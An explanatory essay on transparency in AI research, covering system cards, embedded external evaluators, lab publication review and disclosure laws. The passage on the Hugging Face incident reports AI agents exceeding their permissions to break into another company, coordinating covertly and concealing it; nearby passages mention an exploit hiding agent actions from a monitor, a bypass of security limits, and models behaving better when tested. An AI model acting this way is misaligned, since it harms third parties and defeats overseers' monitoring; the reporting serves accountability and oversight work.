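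NeurIPS later made a checklist compulsory. Under its 2025 rules, the organisers rejected papers without one before review. Authors had to say whether they provided code and data. They could answer "no" and explain why, unless the code was central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. A company can therefore present a result at the field's leading conference without releasing the code that produced it.

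How well outsiders can check a paper's claims depends on what its authors release. In May 2024 the journal *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but no working code. Other scientists could use the model only through a website that capped the number of predictions per day and restricted which molecules they could try. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, pointing out that under *Nature*'s policy, authors are expected to share code. The editors replied that the policy allows exceptions and that much privately funded research is never published in a journal. Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so that November for non-commercial use,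 with the model's weights available to academics on request.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, before publishing a peer-reviewed paper about it. It put the weights online in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in September, along with the comments of eight referees. In response to their questions, DeepSeek toned down passages that described the model in human terms, explained more about its training data and described its safety tests. The referees also worried that the training data might have included test questions, and the final paper reported results on questions published after the model's release. Asked whether R1 had been trained on the output of OpenAI's models, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately copied their reasoning, though the web pages used to train its base model included text written by AI.

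The referees could make DeepSeek answer that question, but they could not verify the answer because the training data stayed private. Outsiders could check the model's behaviour from January because they had the weights. With AlphaFold 3, publication in a leading journal certified results that most readers could not test for six months. Peer review is useful because referees can get labs to explain their work, but it is far too slow to inform a decision about releasing a model. R1 had been public for eight months when the paper appeared.

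### What a system card leaves to trust

Most new commercial models never go through peer review, and the main document outsiders get is the system card, which some companies call a model card. In a keynote reported by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said the standard practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Readers of a card have to trust that the company listed every relevant test and tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities. They also have to trust that the tested version matches the one on sale and that the safeguards work as well for customers as in the laboratory. A card issued at launch can also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still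 using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

A model card also helps outsiders only once it is published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in March 2025 and said it beat competitors by "meaningful margins", but published no model card with it. A six-page card followed three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government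 institutes had taken part in testing.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers had complained that Google refused to confirm the institute's role, so the pressure seems to have worked on that point. The dispute over timing depended on whether a preview counts as a release, since no report was due before release. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. That definition is sensible because people can misuse a preview just as easily. Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model".

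The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure across the industry. The team scores each company on 100 indicators, giving a point for each item of information the company makes public, from the sources of its training data to how people use the model. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The team changed the indicators and the list of companies between editions, so the fall partly reflects those changes. The index scores only disclosure, so a company that discloses poor safety testing can outscore one that tests well but publishes little.

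### What external evaluators have found

External evaluators can test some of the claims in a card that readers would otherwise have to trust. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that these assessments validate its claims and "protect against blind spots". METR found a blind spot in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued that the risks from automated AI research were low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage than its argument assumed. Few readers of a published report could have made these objections with the same authority. METR was objecting to the argument, and Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right.

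Outsiders with access to internal systems can find more concrete problems. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. They also found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

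Such results show that evaluators can find faults, but not that a model is safe when they find none. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from results about settings other than the ones tested. The difficulty is greater because evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is.

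Needing access also makes evaluators dependent on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and computing credit. It lists 19 of its 22 assessments as partnerships with a company. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can test a closed model through the public product, but they may risk a ban or a lawsuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* presented an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith researchers from both.

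### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that they worked there for six days, took no payment and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned fixes.

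The original plan had allowed only two days. The researchers noticed gaps in their data and received a more complete set of transcripts on their third and last visit. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this analysis was often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' own reasoning (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). METR's report still ran to 91 pages and revealed how the agents had planned the attack and tried to conceal it. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months of the episode in less depth.

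OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR's report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that their choices in drafting, editing and redacting had been influenced by a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents if the report was too uncomfortable.

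The evaluators deserve credit for disclosing this, but what they disclosed should trouble anyone who relies on such reports. The tone and emphasis of a 91-page report determine what most readers take from it. Outsiders can't compare the drafts, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's comments made the report fairer or only gentler. OpenAI did not need to make threats, because the evaluators already knew they could investigate again only if invited.

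### Who may publish the findings

The dispute over publication began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the arrangement, and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

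Two people familiar with the private negotiations, however, told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

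Under OpenAI's answer, a company that can remove "confidential information" could still control much of what is published without a veto over the full text, if it also decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract of this type, which barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

#### The case for protecting trade secrets

The companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry valuable methods to a rival, since an evaluator who works at several labs learns things that each would pay to know. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The labs have discussed having staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

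Outside checks are difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Suppose a lab argues that a new model is safe because it is only slightly more powerful than the last one. To check this, an evaluator needs to know how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) has grown since the last model, but competitors would want that figure too.

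One workable way to check a lab's redactions is to show an outside reviewer the full report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions, so METR could see what was missing and comment on whether the public needed it. Sato, a METR researcher, similarly listed what was removed from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. He said none of it affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than the lab to hide an awkward finding.

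Evaluators can need secrecy too, because a company that sees their private questions can train on them and make the test worthless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore treats privacy as something both sides need. It explores cryptography and special hardware that would let an evaluator test a model without seeing the model itself or showing the company the questions. These methods could protect a benchmark, but they would do little for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where people had to read transcripts and question staff.

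#### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators published their own conditions on 18 September in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of each evaluation. Under these conditions, AI companies could not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Each company would bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagreed.

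A few days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced terms that met much of this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content. Newer partners get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

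OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo Research, which will place a team of six at the company for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that.

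| Outside check in 2026 | Who controlled publication | What evaluators could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on several companies, February to March | METR, but a company could withdraw unnamed before approving the use of its information | METR mentioned only those it considered important |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | The public got a broad summary, while OpenAI got all 61 pages | They could not disclose them independently |
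| Hugging Face investigation, July to August | METR, after OpenAI's comments and redactions | That none mattered to the conclusions except where noted |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic approves | No public right reported |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | METR, subject to narrow redactions | METR may challenge them publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Apollo, subject to redactions | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

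METR and Redwood did two of these jobs at OpenAI in the same summer but could discuss the redactions in only one. The terms evidently depended on what the parties negotiated each time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that its own arrangement, which let companies leave silently before publication, was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Readers cannot know whether a company with worse results did so.

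### What the promises and laws leave open

"Employee-like access" is imprecise because employees have different levels of access. A safety researcher may read internal messages and talk to colleagues in person, while a contractor may see only one project. OpenAI's November agreements include no access to its Slack messages, as Mowshowitz points out, and none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. One assessor, Transluce, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public knows least about. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which staff they may question. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase. They are useful, but they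 fall well short of what Altman promised.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could comply by choosing its own evaluator and setting the terms of the review.

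Illinois has made outside auditing a legal requirement with SB 315. Unlike a pledge, a law can force a company to accept an audit. But the audit's usefulness depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, which records the auditor can demand, and how much of the result the public may read. AI auditors also have no body of rules comparable to the long-established accounting standards that financial auditors use. Even the best current AI assessments draw much less on internal information than audits in older industries do.

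Independence is the hardest of these to define. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for it, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. He imagines a company offering an evaluator four times their salary during an evaluation. This shows what the rules would permit, but it is not evidence that anyone has written a biased report. Still, METR and Redwood admitted to feeling pressure over future access.

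### Contract terms for a credible outside check

A lab that wants people to believe an outside report can write most of the necessary safeguards into its contract with the reviewers. The most important is the right to publish without the lab's approval, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the reviewers found no problems or the lab suppressed what they found.

- The evaluator publishes without the company's approval. The company gets a fixed number of days to correct errors and propose redactions, and its comments on tone and emphasis are published with the report.
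- The company may redact only information in categories listed before the work starts. The evaluator marks every cut and states whether it affects the conclusions. If the two sides disagree, a third party reads the unredacted text and decides.
- Both sides publish the scope, including what the company refused to open. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, sets a good minimum: readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible.
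- Evaluators choose whom to interview and can search the original logs. The company confirms in writing that the records are complete.
- A company that withdraws after the work has begun is named, with the date.
- Payment never depends on the findings. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that labs pay into a common fund, which would help if people outside the industry decided how to spend it.
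- Evaluators disclose past work for the company and accept no job from it during the assessment or for a set period afterwards.
- The agreement covers several assessments over a fixed term, and the company cannot end it because of an unfavourable finding.
- The evaluator returns to test the fixes. "Patched" is otherwise one more claim to take on trust.
- In exchange, evaluators keep confidential material on the company's devices, accept a waiting period before working for a rival, and face penalties for leaks.

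## Who decides what a lab may publish

Evaluators had to negotiate for the right to publish, and a lab's own researchers usually have less freedom to do so. An employee with the same findings as METR would ordinarily need the employer's permission to publish them. University scientists mostly decide for themselves when a paper is ready, but in a company several people have to approve a draft, and each can stop it for a different reason.

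### From draft to publication

Some companies review research before publication but rarely disclose the details, as *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) observed. The paper came from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The usual review process has to be inferred from reported cases, and it differs between labs.

| Who | What they mainly look for | What they can do |
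|---|---|---|
| Author | Whether the result is ready, and what publishing it might lead to | Never submit it |
| Team lead | Errors, and hints about unfinished projects | Ask for more work |
| Legal, policy and communications staff | Patentable ideas, private data, statements that could hurt the company | Demand changes |
| Executives | Value to rivals, fit with product plans | Delay or block the paper |
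| Conference or journal | Validity, novelty and significance, sometimes social consequences | Reject it or require revisions |
| Regulator | Danger to the public from the model | Demand disclosure, usually in other documents |

Authors often censor themselves before anyone else sees a draft. The Partnership found that researchers may avoid mentioning the risks of their work because they fear losing funding, having a paper rejected on ethical grounds or provoking a public backlash. They also worry that a long review will let another group publish first.

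The last two rows of the table matter less than they seem to. AI researchers routinely post papers in an open online repository before any journal or conference reviews them, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted. Regulators seldom see a paper in advance. For most company research, internal review is therefore the only review before the public can read the paper.

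### Google's rules of 2023 and 2025

Google's AI researchers published nearly 500 studies between 2019 and early 2023. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, the company's longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing the same newspaper, adds that researchers could release a paper only after Google had built its findings into products.

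This rule ties publication to a product schedule, which the researcher doesn't control. It also doesn't suit results that may never lead to a product, such as a paper showing that a popular method doesn't work. A manager could hold that paper forever or release it the same day, depending on how strictly they apply the rule.

Two years later the *Financial Times* reported tighter rules at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the embargo covers material the company considers strategic, and that one researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine Google releasing the transformer paper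 today.

Six months is a long delay in this field, but blocking a paper outright is more serious. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google DeepMind blocked some papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look worse than its competitors. The company reportedly also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid appearing hostile. One unnamed witness told the *Financial Times* that being barred from publishing kills a researcher's career, and for some scientists the restrictions were the direct reason to leave.

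Google DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. It said it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, and that it still shared hundreds of papers a year, a figure repeated in TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind tightens research release amid AI competition*. The company was candid about competition, but the number of papers it shares doesn't address a complaint about which ones are missing. An unflattering comparison with a rival gives competitors no method to copy but shows customers which product is better, so blocking it protects Google's reputation more than its inventions.

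Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, predicted wider damage, telling The Next Web that it was hard to imagine Google DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). AlphaFold is a weak example because the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI work that mattered to Google's competition with other labs, and predicting protein structures is quite different work.

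### What is known about Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

In the second half of 2025, Meta began requiring its research group FAIR to put its work through an additional review before publishing, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Six people familiar with the matter said that some members saw this as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Meta had been pushing the group to contribute to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

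Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, told colleagues that perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist. Meta's new publication rules were probably only part of his complaint, because The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* also mentions the appointment of another scientist to lead research in the company's superintelligence group.

The best first-hand account of OpenAI's review comes from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked there for six years and helped write several versions of its publication rules. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, written when he left in October 2024, he explained that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company's decisions but thought some constraints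 in industry were reasonable. He named the constraints as one of several reasons for leaving and otherwise spoke warmly of OpenAI, so resentment probably doesn't explain his account.

Brundage describes a problem that can arise even if no reviewer intends it. If five departments each approve 90% of drafts, and their objections are independent, only about 59% of drafts (0.9^5) get through without an objection.

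Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have released a new internal publication rule in 2026. Anthropic's stated policy is still the sentence in its Core Views that says it generally does not publish capability research. The policy does not specify who decides or how a researcher can object. Reuters has reported on the terms the two companies set for visiting evaluators, but employees' confidentiality agreements get much less attention.

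### Two organisations that made secrecy the rule

The companies' restrictions became known mostly through leaks. Two smaller organisations published theirs, along with the reasoning.

#### MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, studies how to keep very capable AI systems under human control. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the problem of publishing dangerous work.

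MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explains the policy with two comparisons. The first is interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer without speeding them up, and if MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. The second is probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, which can. Publishing discoveries of this kind could help others build the systems MIRI feared.

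MIRI argued that nobody can tell in advance which kind of discovery a basic insight will be, and that finding out may take years. It therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

MIRI's other main argument was that secrecy helped its researchers think. They reported that they shied away from ideas that might have dangerous uses, because they would first have to work out whether the ideas were safe to share. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. MIRI also considered its early ideas too unfinished to help many outsiders, and thought that writing them up took time from research.

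These arguments conflict a little. If machine learning researchers have no use for MIRI's theories, publishing them would seem to do little harm. MIRI would answer that a theory can be useless today and powerful in ten years. That is true of some mathematics, but it is also true of nearly any basic research and would justify withholding most of it. The evidence about freer thinking consists of reports from people who had chosen the arrangement, with no comparison group. MIRI openly acknowledged the main drawback, that it would be harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

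Outsiders can't tell from the policy whether secrecy produces better safety research, because they haven't seen the results. By 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus.

#### Conjecture

Conjecture, an AI company in London, adopted a more detailed system in 2022. It was worried about information hazards (risks from the spread of true information), especially findings that would make human-level AI arrive sooner. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* notes that such findings can come up during safety research, so the company expected some employees to handle them.

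The policy requires staff to label every project. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* defines three labels:

- **Secret.** Staff may share the information only with specific individuals.
- **Private.** Staff may share it with a loosely defined group.
- **Public.** Staff may share it with everyone, though they should still use discretion.

At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may mention to others. The lab admits that this list is itself a minor security risk but considers it necessary for coordination. Ideally, employees with no need to know should not even learn how many secret projects exist. But staff who are asked directly should say that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

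Researchers have to talk to somebody, and under a plain ban on publishing they must guess who already knows a secret. With a list, they can check. The policy gives less guidance on what should be secret, leaving that largely to project leaders and a coordinator with access to everything. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, so an employee who disagreed with his classification had nobody higher up to ask.

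### Rules set by the field

Field-wide rules could spare each lab from inventing its own. The Partnership on AI made the most complete attempt at such rules in May 2021, after two years of meetings with researchers. It found that researchers disagreed widely, with some thinking that the consequences of their work were not their concern and others feeling responsible but not knowing what to do.

The Partnership made two recommendations to each of three groups.

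| Addressed to | First recommendation | Second recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report the paper's contribution, likely consequences and computing power | Make discussion of consequences normal |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early, while plans can still change | Praise people who identify risks |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how seriously authors have considered consequences | Set up a separate review for risky papers |

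Two details make this more workable than it looks from the list. First, the Partnership wanted authors to discuss what their own paper adds, rather than repeat a general warning about surveillance in every paper on face recognition. The length of the discussion would depend on the size of the advance, and a small one might need only a sentence and a reference. Second, ordinary referees would judge whether authors had engaged with the possible consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature, while the separate review would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish.

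Early review has the best argument behind it, because a team that spots a problem during planning can change the experiment, while a conference that spots it a year later can only accept or reject the paper. The Partnership acknowledged that its proposals could create a false sense of security, cause resentment or limit open inquiry.

#### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

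In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the papers at the conference and looked at how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance and the right incentives. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample closely and found that the statements varied in how specific they were and how they expressed uncertainty. Neither result is surprising, because most authors had never written such a statement and a frank account of possible harms could only make referees more worried about the paper. The studies can't show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research, because they examined only the statements.

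NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and put a question about societal impact into its checklist, alongside questions on reproducibility and research ethics. Authors can answer that the question doesn't apply. The question is easier to complete than a separate statement, but also easier to ignore. The conference kept a procedure for technical reviewers to refer papers to ethics reviewers, which is close to the Partnership's last recommendation.

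The field adopted parts of the Partnership on AI's advice for conferences, but the leading labs were less willing to follow its advice on computing power. The Partnership wanted authors to report how much they used because the figure shows how expensive a result would be to reproduce, for an honest scientist or for somebody with bad intentions. In 2023, two years after that advice, OpenAI left the figure out of its GPT-4 report. No conference could require it, because OpenAI published the report itself.

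### What the law makes labs disclose

Governments have so far required labs to publish documents about the risks of their models but have not regulated research papers. Three sets of rules matter most.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

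A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who work on such risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it would not protect a researcher who posted an unapproved paper.

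New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and likewise allows redactions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

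| Rule | What the public gets | What a company may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Trade secrets and security details, with a stated justification |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar documents from 2027 | Trade secrets and security details |
| EU code of practice | A summary where risk makes it necessary | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

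A lab could comply with all three of these rules and still block every paper its researchers write, including those on training methods, failed experiments or its product's unflattering effects on society. California's rule on redactions is still a useful model for internal decisions, because it requires a company to describe the kind of information it withholds and give a reason.

### When review protects the company

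A company has fair reasons to review papers that carry its name, since a draft may contain customers' data or reveal an invention before the company has applied for a patent. Review becomes a problem when reviewers use quality or responsibility as a pretext for removing criticism. The best-documented dispute over this took place at Google in 2020.

#### Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. With Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that ever-larger language models consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. Google was building such models. In November 2020 managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had objected, and she set conditions for staying.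 Google declined to meet them and said it was accepting her resignation, but she says the company fired her.

Jeff Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the draft a day before the deadline, when the company needed two weeks to review it, and that it did not meet Google's standard for publication. He said they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Other researchers at Google replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice and normally checked for confidential material, not missing references.

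Dean's criticism of the paper may have been correct. Authors do overlook relevant work, and the usual remedy is to tell them what to add. Google's demand is harder to explain on those grounds, because removing the employees' names would have left every supposed error in place and only separated the company from the argument. Referees for a conference on fairness in computing accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. Their decision suggests that the paper could be repaired, though it doesn't prove that Dean was wrong about the missing references.

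Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review. Researchers had to consult policy, legal or public relations staff before exploring subjects such as face analysis (Acharya, 2020, *Google Researchers Are Forced To Hide The Real Nature Of AI*). The review covered dozens of issues, including China and bias in Google's own services. Reviewers had demanded changes to at least three papers to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light.

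Dean conceded in February 2021 that the review "is and was confusing", according to *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Reuters, via ARY News). Google promised to clarify it and began testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said most papers would not need extra vetting. These changes would help with confusion and delay, but would not address the more serious complaint that reviewers could ask for a more flattering paper.

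#### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in 2025. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to *Wired*'s sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of his team had also left. Landymore's *Closed Book* reports that four people told *Wired* OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on how AI might harm the economy.

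OpenAI answered that its economists do rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it was itself releasing the technology.

The case against OpenAI is weaker than the one against Google. Most of the sources were anonymous and no disputed draft is public, so the withheld work may have been poor. Kwon's argument is still a bad reason to hold back a finding. If AI is about to eliminate a type of job, the people who do it benefit from knowing early, whether or not OpenAI has a solution.

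### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders can rarely find out why a manager rejected a paper, and the manager may have had several reasons. A lab can still design its procedure so that a commercial decision is hard to pass off as a safety measure.

The reviewer should have to write down who could use the paper, what they could do with it, and why they can't do it already. Calling the paper "sensitive" or saying it's "not the right time" isn't enough. Commercial reasons should go on the same form under their own heading, so that a company can delay a paper to protect a product without falsely claiming that the paper is dangerous.

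When a lab objects to a paper, the change it requests has to address the reason for the objection. If one set of instructions is dangerous, the lab can cut those instructions and publish the rest. If the references are incomplete, the authors can complete them. Google's request to take names off a paper could only address a concern about reputation.

It also helps to imagine the opposite result, for example that Gemini beat its competitors on the same test, or that AI creates more jobs than it destroys. If the lab would have published that version, the danger can't lie in the method, and the reviewer is objecting to the answer. Google DeepMind's reported reluctance to expose flaws in rivals' systems is an exception, because such a paper might have helped Google commercially. In that case, the lab seems more likely to have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

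Every delay needs an end date, after which the paper comes out unless somebody renews the decision and gives a new reason. Without an end date, a busy manager can suppress a paper by forgetting about it. The author should also be able to see the objections and who made them, and to appeal to someone who doesn't run the affected product. Gebru's dispute might have gone differently if she had been able to answer her critics directly.

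| Rule | Main reason given or reported | When a withheld paper comes out |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Insights might help build dangerous AI, and privacy helps researchers think | When MIRI decides to release it |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Findings might speed up the arrival of human-level AI | No general date |
| Google, 2023 | Competition | Once the findings are in products |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Competition | After up to six months, though some papers never appear |
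| Meta, 2025 | Contribution to products, help to competitors | No date reported |

The two organisations with the strongest safety arguments for withholding results set no deadline for publishing them, while the clearest deadline comes from a company protecting its commercial lead. This is understandable, because commercial secrets go out of date on a fairly predictable schedule and dangerous results may not. A safety-minded lab therefore has to set a date to review its decision, even if it can't set one for publication.

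A lab could also report each year how many papers it delayed or refused to publish, and why, without revealing their contents. If a company said that every refusal was for safety, readers would be right to doubt it, because a company with a product to sell also has commercial reasons to withhold results.

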